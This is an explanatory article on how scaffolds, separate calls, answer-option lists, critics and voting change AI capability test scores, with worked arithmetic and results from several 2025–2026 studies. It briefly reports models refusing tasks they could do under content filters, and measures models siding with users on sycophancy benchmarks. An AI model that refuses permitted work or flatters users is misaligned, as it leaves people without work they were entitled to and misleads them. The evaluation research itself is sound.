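# Guardrails in AI capability tests: separate calls, restricted choices, and what happens to scores without them

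## What guardrails are in a capability test, and what the score then measures

A capability test measures how well an AI model does a set of tasks, such as answering exam questions, repairing software or analysing data. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and governments and outside researchers run their own tests. In many tests, the evaluator also helps the model by splitting the task into pieces, listing the permitted answers, choosing the data in advance or giving advice. A guardrail is help that keeps the model on a workable approach by splitting the task or limiting the model's choices. Guardrails can make a test cheaper to run and easier to grade, and sometimes a model cannot finish the task without them. But they also handle part of the task, so the score measures the model's ability combined with the evaluator's help.

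"Guardrail" more commonly means a limit on what an AI system may tell its users. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses it that way in the glossary of a pilot test programme, where a guardrail specifies which information an application may share and which it must withhold. One chatbot in the pilot had to avoid television spoilers. It violated its guardrail if it gave away a plot twist or withheld harmless facts about the actors. Such a content filter restricts the model, whereas a guardrail in a test's set-up helps it do the task. But a content filter can also lower a test score by making a model refuse tasks it could do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI bodies. It tells evaluators to record whether such safeguards were on,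 because refusals can lower the score in this way.

### How a test runs

Every test consists of calls. A call is one request to a model and the model's reply. The model receives only what is in the request, which includes nothing from earlier calls unless someone copies it in. The instructions in the request are called the prompt. In the simplest test, each question takes one call, and a program compares the reply with an answer key.

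Longer tasks need an agent, which is a model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The software around the model is the scaffold, often called a "harness". It builds the prompts, provides the tools, and runs and ends the loop. For example, if the task is to repair a fault in a program, the scaffold sends the model a description of the fault and a list of tools, perhaps just a command line. The model replies with a command. The scaffold executes it, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back for the next call. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or the budget runs out. The budget may limit time, money, steps, attempts or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

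Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, the full record of it a transcript, and the logic that scores it a grader. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Scaffolds vary widely in how much they do. Among those compared in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), mini-swe-agent offers a single command-line tool and kills any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit. A minimal scaffold is a simple loop with one or a few general tools and no prescribed steps. People who say they tested an agent "unscaffolded" usually mean they used a minimal scaffold, since a model with no scaffold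 could not run a command or open a file.

### The score as a function of the set-up

All of this can go into one line:

score = S(model, scaffold, prompt, task, budget)

The task here includes its grader. A headline with a model's name and a percentage specifies only one of the five things the score depends on. Adding the name of the benchmark (a standard set of tasks) specifies the task too, but not the scaffold, prompt or budget, and changing any of these can change the score.

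Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use a shorter version, B(M, H), in which H stands for everything around the model M. Their examples include SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. With one standard scaffold, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, replaced the standard scaffold. That 9.5-point gain is larger than the 4.9-point range across the six models. These are leaderboard figures, not results from a controlled experiment. Changing the scaffold usually changes the prompt too, and often the budget, so the gain reflects the combined effect of everything that changed.

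The score depends just as much on how many attempts the model gets and how they are counted. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran a coding model called DeepSWE-preview ten times on the same 500 tasks in the same scaffold. A company could report that the model solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% if one success in five attempts is enough, or 15.5% if all five must succeed.

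Even the first argument, the model, is not clearly defined. The International Network's guide warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one allows shorter inputs. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers, could count as part of the model or part of the budget.

Measured capability is the value of S in one stated set-up. What the model could do in any set-up is a different quantity, and nobody observes it directly. Elicitation is the work of getting closer to it, with better prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. The distance still to go is the elicitation gap:

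elicitation gap = score in the best set-up available − score in the given set-up

Both terms use the same model and task. Since evaluators can only compare set-ups that someone has built, a measured gap is a lower bound. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and file reading, and found that a single model's scores differed by up to 28 percentage points. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect; counting them as failures reduces the same model's gap to 14 points. Starace calls scores from a single scaffold "scaffold-conditional estimates", a term that fits nearly every agent score in circulation.

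The scaffold does not always matter this much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success and failure, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The scaffold mainly affected token use. The model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the minimal scaffold and 1.3 million in Pi. Under a tight token cap, a difference like that could easily affect the score. On another benchmark, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that the scaffold accounted for more of the variation (2.9%) than the model (0.8%), though it used only 15 tasks per combination and one trial of each. The effects of model and scaffold therefore have to be measured for each benchmark, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers rarely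 do this directly.

What readers can conclude from a score therefore depends on what they want to know. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put this into numbers for 22 benchmarks. They divide the variation in scores into signal, the differences that bear on the question, and noise, the other variation that could change the ranking:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

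The resulting reliability lies between 0 and 1. If a model does unusually well in one scaffold, that is useful information for a buyer choosing a finished product, but noise for someone ranking the models themselves, because the advantage may vanish in another scaffold. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, since most of the benchmarks with detailed data had only two or three scaffolds to compare.

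### Structure, restriction and information

Help from the evaluator comes as structure, restriction or information, and each takes a different job away from the model.

Structure means splitting one task into parts (decomposition) and handling each in a separate call, so the model no longer has to work out the order of the steps or keep track of the whole task. In one of Starace's scaffolds, the model first writes a plan without any tools, and a fresh prompt then passes the plan on for execution. Splitting a task can also do damage, because each call receives only what the scaffold passes to it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested a scaffold that split multiple-choice questions into sub-questions and left the answer options out of most calls.

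Restriction means limiting the answers, actions, datasets or methods that the model may select, which rules out wrong choices in advance. Information means hints, such as the file that contains the fault, the name of a suitable statistical method, or a worked example. A hint makes the right option easier to find without removing any others, so it is not strictly a guardrail, but the two often occur together. For example, a list of approved datasets restricts the choice and also reveals that suitable data exist and roughly what they look like. Asking for a plan before any code splits the task and also shows the model that planning comes first.

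Evaluators can also give a model advice in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Numberwang* (eggsyntax and ncase, 2025) tested models on a small version of scientific research, in which they had to discover a hidden rule about lists of integers. Suppose a model tends to settle on its first idea in a task like this. The evaluator can write once in the prompt that it should consider several hypotheses. That advice stays the same whatever the model does next, and the model has to remember it and notice when it applies. Or the evaluator can build a scaffold that reads each reply, asks for more hypotheses if there is only one, and points out when the latest result contradicts the hypothesis.

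Fixed advice belongs to the prompt in S, and feedback that depends on the model's output belongs to the scaffold. The feedback helps the model much more, because recognizing that a result has refuted one's idea is a large part of doing science, and the scaffold does that step for the model. The model still gets credit for catching an error if the scaffold only calls it a second time to review its own work, but the evaluator gets the credit if a hand-written rule catches the error.

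### An invented test in five steps

A test might ask an AI to check an empirical claim with public data, such as the claim that smoking falls in countries that raise tobacco taxes. In the guarded version, the evaluator makes a separate call to the model for each of the five steps in the work, copies earlier results into each new request, and supplies a list of ten vetted datasets. In the unguarded version, the model gets web search, a tool for running code, and a single instruction to test the claim with public data.

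| Step | With guardrails | Without guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| State a hypothesis | The first call asks for one testable hypothesis | The model must see for itself that the claim needs sharpening |
| Choose a dataset | The second call shows ten vetted datasets and asks for one of them | The model searches the open web and judges what it finds |
| Plan the analysis | The third call asks for a plan that fits the hypothesis and the dataset | The model may plan, or start coding at once |
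| Write and run code | The fourth call asks for code, which the evaluator's software runs | The model writes and runs code, and decides whether to trust the output |
| Interpret the result | The fifth call supplies the output and asks for a conclusion | The model decides when it has enough, and writes its conclusion |

Both versions use the same model, claim, grader and total budget. They differ in two guardrails, the separate calls and the list, so a gap between the scores would not show which one mattered. Testing two more versions would settle this, one with five calls and an open search, and one with a single instruction and the list.

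Real tests are much like the invented one. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) has models carry out a data analysis in nine steps, each in a separate call. Its instructions for choosing a dataset are more specific than those given to students, because models often failed to pick a suitable one and then could not complete the remaining steps. The paper acknowledges that a stricter evaluation would remove the separation between steps. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compares two versions of a social-science research pipeline built on the same model: an unconstrained version and one constrained by human checkpoints and fixed data-processing code. A smaller experiment then switches the checkpoints and the fixed code on and off separately, which is the same remedy as the two further versions of the invented test.

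### The statistics needed to compare two scores

A percentage point (pp) is the difference between two percentages. A rise from 50% to 60% is 10 pp, but a relative rise of 20%.

Scores vary between runs even when the settings are identical. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their set-ups ten times. One model, Qwen3-32B, solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. Across all the set-ups, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero did not eliminate the variation. A difference of 2 or 3 percentage points between a single run with a guardrail and a single run without it may therefore be due to chance, and repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance.

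A confidence interval expresses the remaining uncertainty as a range. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 95% interval as the result of a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. In one of its examples, the difference between two systems is +0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to +0.0074. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference.

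A report should also state what its interval estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for the wider universe is larger because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it, and beyond a certain point only adding questions will narrow that interval. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly separates variation in an agent's behaviour from uncertainty about its benchmark score.

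Researchers often want to show that a guardrail makes no difference, but a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence for this. A small test can produce that result even when the true effect is large, because its confidence interval is wide. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the difference is negligible. The researcher sets a margin in advance, which is the largest difference that would still count as negligible, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction.

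Gringras studied how scaffolds change scores on safety benchmarks, using about 60,000 scored answers and an equivalence margin of ±2 pp. A standard agent loop lowered the average score by 0.8 pp. With so much data, even that small drop was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. The loop still passed the equivalence test because the data ruled out a change as large as 2 pp, but it would have failed with a margin of ±0.5 pp. The scaffold that lost the answer options lowered the average by 7.3 pp (interval 6.4 to 8.1), far outside the margin. Both figures are averages over six models and four benchmarks, and the changes for some individual models were much larger.

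## Splitting a task into separate calls

In the guarded version of the tobacco-tax test, the evaluator's software carries results from one call to the next. It copies only the hypothesis from the first reply into a template for the second request, and later calls work the same way. If the first reply also mentioned that smoking had been falling for years before the tax went up, the request to plan the analysis would not include that information.

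Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, write such a chain as a recursion. Slightly simplified, it is

xᵢ₊₁ = ψ(M(φ(xᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the information carried forward after step i, φ is the template that turns it into a prompt, M is the model, and ψ is the code that extracts the information for the next call from the model's reply. The evaluator writes φ and ψ, and all the information a call receives about earlier steps has passed through both.

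Most runs also need a check, and some need a way to join the parts. Code can check whether a reply has the right format or whether a program runs, and another call or a person can judge what code cannot. In a chain like the tobacco-tax test, the last call produces the result. When the parts run side by side, one more call usually reads all the partial answers and combines them.

The evaluator can fix the split in code or leave it to the model. With a fixed split, every run has the same steps in the same order. The evaluator can read the templates in advance to check what information each call will receive, but a badly designed template harms every run. When the model plans the split, its first call writes the sub-tasks, so the test still measures planning, but the evaluator loses control over what the later calls receive. In a pilot, Gringras tried the Recursive Language Model, a scaffold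 in which the model decides how many sub-calls to make, and the model made between 3 and 12 per question. The answer options reached 78% to 88% of the sub-calls, but the benchmark's instructions reached none.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each of the five steps succeeds with probability 0.9 and no later step can repair an earlier failure. The chance that all five succeed is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

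Now add a check after each step that catches 80% of failures and allows one retry. A step can succeed at once, or it can fail, get caught and succeed on the second try:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972

The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.972⁵, or about 0.87. The score has gone up by 28 points, but the model is no better at any step than before.

The same arithmetic also shows how far a chain can run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the number of steps H at which the chance of a flawless run drops to s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

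H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at the seventh step. With a per-step chance of 0.972, this happens at the 25th step, and with 0.99, at the 69th. Small gains per step allow much longer chains, which is why checks look attractive to anyone building a chain.

The figure of 0.87 rests on two assumptions that real checks and models break. The first is that the check never rejects correct work. If it wrongly rejects one correct result in five, and the retry's result is kept whatever it is, each step succeeds with probability 0.954 and the chain with probability 0.79. The second is that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. This is optimistic, because a step that has just failed is more likely than average to be hard. If retries succeed only half the time, the chain's success probability drops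 to 0.73. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the check doesn't help and the probability stays at 0.59.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps also assumes that the steps fail independently, which can make the estimate for the full task too low. If nine claims in ten are easy at every step and the tenth is impossible at every step, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and so does the whole chain. The evaluator therefore has to run the full task, because step scores alone do not give its score.

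### When errors feed on earlier errors

Turns in a single long conversation are also not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so models could fail only in execution. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was still error-free after turn 15 in fewer than half of its runs. A model with a constant 0.99 probability of getting each turn right would have been error-free in 86% of runs.

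Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, which could have been due to the growing length of the input or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. With an error-free history, the largest models (over 200 billion parameters) were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length did not cause their decline. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to continue a text in a likely way, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

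This gives separate calls an advantage, because a fresh call that receives the current total but not the transcript has no record of earlier errors to continue. The researchers got a similar effect by keeping only the last few turns in view, which let Gemma3-12B go on for longer. This worked because the next turn needed only the running total. A data analysis is harder to split this way, since a choice from the first step may matter again in the fourth.

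Reasoning models have less to gain from separate calls. When the Qwen3 models could reason before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. The finding also comes from an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks and judged that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated web shop and 48% on a text-based household simulation. These are loose estimates, because whether a given step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

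How finely to divide a task is less clear. When the researchers split the same number of additions into many short turns or a few long ones, no division was best for all models. Qwen3-32B did poorly with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either the most turns or the fewest, and badly in between.

### Voting over very small steps

Meyerson and colleagues split a task as far as possible, with a scaffold that used a separate call for each move. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Each call received the rules, a written strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. At an error rate of one in a thousand per move, a chain this long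 has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

So the scaffold held a vote on every move. It repeated the same call until one answer was ahead of all others by k votes. Let p be the probability of the right answer, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree with each other. Then the vote picks the right answer with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and the chance of a flawless run is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. With p = 0.999 and a million steps, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a flawless run. A lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The researchers ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and a lead of three. It finished without an error.

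In the five-step example, with p = 0.9 and a lead of three, the formula gives each step a 0.9986 probability of success and the whole chain 0.993, using fewer than four calls per step on average. But the vote works only if correct replies match, as correct disk moves do. Good plans for analysing tobacco taxes almost never match. Matching also gets harder as steps get bigger, because long replies rarely agree in full. In the paper's cost formula, the cost of voting therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each call. Voting also fails when the most common answer is wrong, because extra votes make that answer more likely to win.

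Votes can also be wrong together. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To guard against this, the scaffold discarded any reply that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked again. The error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once a reply passed roughly 700 tokens. To see whether errors came in clusters, the researchers counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such moves at most. There were many more when the scaffold accepted long replies and used a program to repair faulty formatting, and discarding suspect replies removed some of them. The repair program, which an evaluator might reasonably add, let through answers from calls that had already gone wrong.

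Voting helped much less in the test by Sinha and colleagues. They had Gemma3-12B vote on each running total, using as many tokens in all as it would have used to reason step by step, and gained very little. One likely reason is that all the votes in a turn were based on the same conversation history, including its mistakes, so they tended to be wrong together. The Hanoi calls included no history beyond the previous move and gave the model room to work out the answer.

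The million flawless moves mainly show that GPT-4.1 mini makes a single well-specified move correctly about 99.9% of the time. The researchers put the strategy in every prompt and defined in advance what counted as a step and what information had to pass to the next one. They say this openly, and they distinguish execution, which they tested, from "insights" about how to solve a problem, which they did not. Supplying the strategy was only modest help in this case, since models usually propose the same one when they have to find it themselves. An early version of the system also lets the model split problems itself, with some calls breaking a problem into two simpler ones and others voting on which split to use. The researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers. Nobody knows yet how often open-ended work can be split into small, checkable steps.

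### What makes a check useful

A check can come from outside the model, for example from software that runs a program and reports the result, or from another call to a model. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) compared the two on 80 programming problems in five deliberately bizarre languages, including Whitespace, which consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solve all 80 in Python, so any difficulty comes from the languages.

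Three of the set-ups gave the model up to five rounds to get a program right. In the simplest, an interpreter ran the program, and the model received the error messages and a comparison of the actual output with the expected output. Another added a critic, a second call that explained what went wrong but could not write code. The most complex divided the work among a planner that outlined the algorithm, a coder that translated the outline into code, and a critic that reported failures to the planner.

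GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, did best on a language called Befunge-98, where it solved 9 of the 80 problems with the interpreter's output alone, 8 with the critic added and 7 with the planner. Sharma and Chopra found no significant difference with and without the critic (p = 0.803) and conclude that it adds nothing. The result does not establish this, because they did not run an equivalence test and the scores are very close to zero. No model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter.

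Adding up the published results for all five models and all five languages gives a fuller picture:

| Set-up | Solved, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 26 |
| Eight separate attempts, no feedback | 37 |
| Up to five rounds with the interpreter's output | 46 |
| The same, with a critic | 30 |
| Planner, coder and critic, with the interpreter's output | 32 |

If anything, the critic made results worse, and by more than you would expect from a p-value of 0.803. It was probably no better informed than the call it was criticizing, since both came from models that barely knew the languages. But all three iterative set-ups included the interpreter, so the comparison cannot show how much a critic would help on its own.

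The table also shows that about half of the gain from feedback could have come from extra attempts alone, though the comparison is rough because the eight separate attempts used a higher temperature. The interpreter's output was also unusually informative. It included the expected output from the tests that decide the score, so in effect the model had five tries with part of the answer key in view. Programmers often have tests to work against, so this can be a fair set-up for measuring how well a model repairs code. The tobacco-tax test has no equivalent, because running the analysis code shows whether it crashes but not whether it used the wrong dataset.

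Asking a model to check its own work also gives mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before each new addition, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text used up the available input length and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

A critic can also turn right answers into wrong ones. One scaffold that Gringras tested adds a second call that checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or factually incorrect content, after which the first call may revise it once. On average this changed scores by only −0.8 pp, but the effect varied by test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 87.6%. BBQ, a test of social bias, describes people in a short passage and asks which of them did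 something. The passage doesn't always contain the answer, and when it doesn't, the only correct reply is that nobody can tell. The critic raised accuracy on these unanswerable items from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.9% to 67.9%.

This is the false alarm problem from the arithmetic above, at about the same rate, with a net loss of one correct answer in five. A critic told to look for bias apparently objected to answers that named a person even when the passage supported them. An evaluator who adds a checking call should therefore count both the errors it catches and the correct answers it overturns.

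### What a split can destroy

The largest drops in score in the study by Gringras came from the scaffold that let the model split the question. The study compared three scaffolds with direct calls on six models, and most of its 60,112 scores measure safety, not capability. Its four benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA, a set of opinion questions that test whether a model sides with the user (sycophancy), and a set of requests that test whether it refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. TruthfulQA comes closest to a capability test, since its score is the share of correct answers.

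On average, 75.9% of the answers to direct calls were safe or correct, compared with 75.1% with an agent loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with the splitting scaffold, called map-reduce. The agent loop had little chance to make a difference, because its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function for the prompt, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. In the others it answered in a single call, much as it would have without the loop.

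Map-reduce works in three stages. One call breaks the question into sub-questions. Separate worker calls answer these, and each worker sees its own sub-question and the benchmark's general instructions but not the original question. A final call, the reducer, receives the original question together with the workers' answers and gives the final answer. To find out what got lost on the way, Gringras recorded 723 calls from 150 map-reduce runs on three of the models and searched them for answer options:

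| Call | Number recorded | Contained answer options | Contained words from the benchmark's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | 150 | 75 | 3 |
| First worker | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Second worker | 148 | 3 | 148 |
| Third worker | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| Reducer | 150 | 75 | 150 |

Half of the splitting calls included the answer options, and the reducer received them too, but the workers almost never did. Nobody had decided to remove them. The splitting call wrote sensible sub-questions but did not copy the options into them, so the workers answered open questions and the reducer had to fit their answers to the list of options.

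On a BBQ item with the options Robert, Margaret and "not answerable", a worker that sees only a question about who did it may well name somebody. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased choices on the unanswerable items rose from 2.7% with direct calls to 28.9% with map-reduce. Missing options cannot fully explain the increase, because models did slightly better on BBQ in a separate experiment that posed its questions without any options. Across the map-reduce runs, 91.9% of errors were confident wrong answers rather than garbled replies.

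To test the explanation directly, Gringras added the options back to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models answered 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions in this version:

| Model | Correct with direct calls | Correct with map-reduce | Correct with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
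| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The lost options account for nearly all of Opus's drop in score. Restoring them recovered none of Llama 4's drop, so that must have another cause. The shares for the models in between are imprecise. For GPT-5.2, for example, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%. The restored version also changed the wording of the workers' prompts, which could have affected scores too.

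The damage does not seem to come from the extra reasoning or the extra calls. Gringras tested the reasoning by asking five models to think step by step before answering, in one call with the answer options included. On 200 questions, this changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 pp, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 pp on the same questions. When three workers each saw the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers, models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice questions right, the same number as with direct calls. A small comparison on 50 BBQ questions also suggests that the number of calls is not the problem. DeepSeek lost 28 pp with the main study's map-reduce scaffold and 4 pp with the version in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. LangChain's version shows the workers the original question.

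Losing information can occasionally help if the information was misleading. The sycophancy questions begin with a self-description of the user and test whether the model agrees with that person. With map-reduce, Llama 4's rate of independent answers rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, while Opus's fell from 49.0% to 32.2%. Gringras searched the sub-questions for the user's politics, values and opinions, and found them in about half of Opus's sets and a quarter of Llama 4's. Models sided with the user 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions included such details and 60.3% of the time when they did not. This exploratory, after-the-fact analysis shows only a correlation, but it fits the other evidence that the effect of a split depends on what the splitting call happens to copy.

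The part of the study most relevant to capability tests is a control set of 500 factual questions about AI, unrelated to safety. No scaffold significantly lowered any model's score on it, and Opus gained 10.8 percentage points with map-reduce. This does not prove that splitting is harmless for factual questions. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the control answers switched between right and wrong, and the switches in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The questions were also unusually robust to losing their options. Each had only two, and a typical question asks whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism (a standard component of language models), so a worker can guess that the options are yes and no. On TruthfulQA, where the options are whole statements and the model has to pick the true one, map-reduce lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 64.2%.

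Another caution is that Gringras built the test pipeline mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Without Opus, the average loss from map-reduce falls from 7.3 to 5.6 percentage points, still far outside the 2-point margin. The results are also specific to the scaffolds and prompts tested, and a map-reduce scaffold with a better splitting prompt might lose much less.

The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in the study's scores and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%, a result that could easily mislead an evaluator. The scaffold's share is small partly because two of the three scaffolds changed scores little on average, and partly because gains and losses offset each other. Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA by 19.3 pp but raised them on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 pp. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark, meaning how much a scaffold's effect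 differs between benchmarks, explains 1.5%. The effect on a single model's score on a single benchmark can be far larger. DeepSeek gained 9.7 pp on TruthfulQA with the critic and lost 37.8 pp with map-reduce, so the choice between these two ways of adding calls changed its score by 47.5 pp.

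## Restricting answers, actions and output formats

Giving a model a list of answer options can help it a lot, as Gringras found when map-reduce left the options out. With a list, even a model that knows nothing can score above zero by guessing. The list also shows the model possibilities it might not have thought of, and rules out choices that would ruin every later step, such as picking a dataset with no tax rates. But a list can omit the best option, and a wrong option can lead a model to a mistake it would not otherwise have made.

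### What a list of datasets does to the score

In the tobacco-tax test, suppose that the model finds a suitable dataset in an open search 60% of the time. The evaluator then supplies a list of ten datasets, four of them suitable, and the model picks a suitable one 95% of the time. The list has raised the score by 35 points, but someone who picked from it at random would succeed 40% of the time. The usual correction for chance is

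corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.95 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.92

The formula assumes that the model either recognizes a suitable dataset, with probability k, or picks at random. Its score is then k + (1 − k) × 0.40, and solving for k gives the correction. Real models often have partial knowledge. A model that rules out five of the six unsuitable datasets and then guesses among the remaining five datasets succeeds 80% of the time. The formula gives k = 0.67 for this model, although it never recognized a suitable dataset.

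Even a perfect correction for luck would not make 0.92 a measure of the ability to find data, because the evaluator had already thought of what data might exist, located them and checked that they cover the right countries and years. In an open search there are so many datasets that random picks almost never succeed, so the 60% needs practically no correction. Another model might also score 0.92 on the list but find a suitable dataset in only 10% of open searches, and the list scores would not show the difference.

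The list also affects the result of the whole test. If each of the other four steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the rest, the chain succeeds 39% of the time with an open search and 62% with the list. It would still succeed 26% of the time with a random pick from the list. Some tests of AI research go further and fix the dataset in advance, so the chain succeeds whenever the remaining steps do.

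### Choosing an answer or producing one

Random guessing on multiple-choice questions gives an average score of one divided by the number of options, but a model can score much higher from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each, it was right 39% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. On the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, it was right 83% of the time.

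Adding answer options does not necessarily help. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, which lowers the chance of a lucky guess to 10%, but a language model wrote many of the extra wrong answers. The trained model still picked the right option 41% of the time, which is 31 points above chance, compared with 14 points above chance on MMLU.

This makes the correction for chance uncertain. A score of 80% on MMLU-Pro becomes 0.78 if the floor is 10% and 0.66 if it is 41%. The 0.66 may be too low, because a model that sees the question does not have to rely on clues in the options. The same small model got only 23% from the options alone before its special training.

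Models can also use the options to detect their own mistakes. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models write longer replies to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options. They typically solve the problem first, and if their result is not on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. A model that makes an arithmetic slip in an open question has no list to check its result against.

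The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B hard mathematics problems in both multiple-choice and open-answer formats. They measured agreement between the results with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself. When the model instead judged each option separately as true or false, it scored about 50% overall, close to its 52% on open answers. Agreement was still only 0.43 because the model often succeeded on different problems in the two formats, so similar average scores do not show that two formats measure the same thing.

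Open answers used to be hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues have a second model check whether a reply matches the reference answer, and its grades agreed with human graders' about as well as the human graders' agreed with each other. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20% without the answer options, and the rankings of several models changed. But this kind of grading needs questions that make sense without the options and have a single correct answer. Keeping only those removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics.

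Gringras compared the formats on 220 matched items with five models. Each model answered every item twice in each format, once directly and once using several calls that each included the whole question. The table combines the direct and multi-call results.

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open answers | Change without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |
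| AI factual recall | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |

On MMLU, all five models scored 7 to 11 points higher with answer options than without them. On the sycophancy questions, the rate of independent answers was 19.6 points higher without options. One possible reason is that the multiple-choice version shows the model the agreeable answer as a tempting wrong option, while in the open version the model has to come up with that answer itself.

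The answer format changed which model scored best on sycophancy. With multiple choice, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1%. With open answers, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%.

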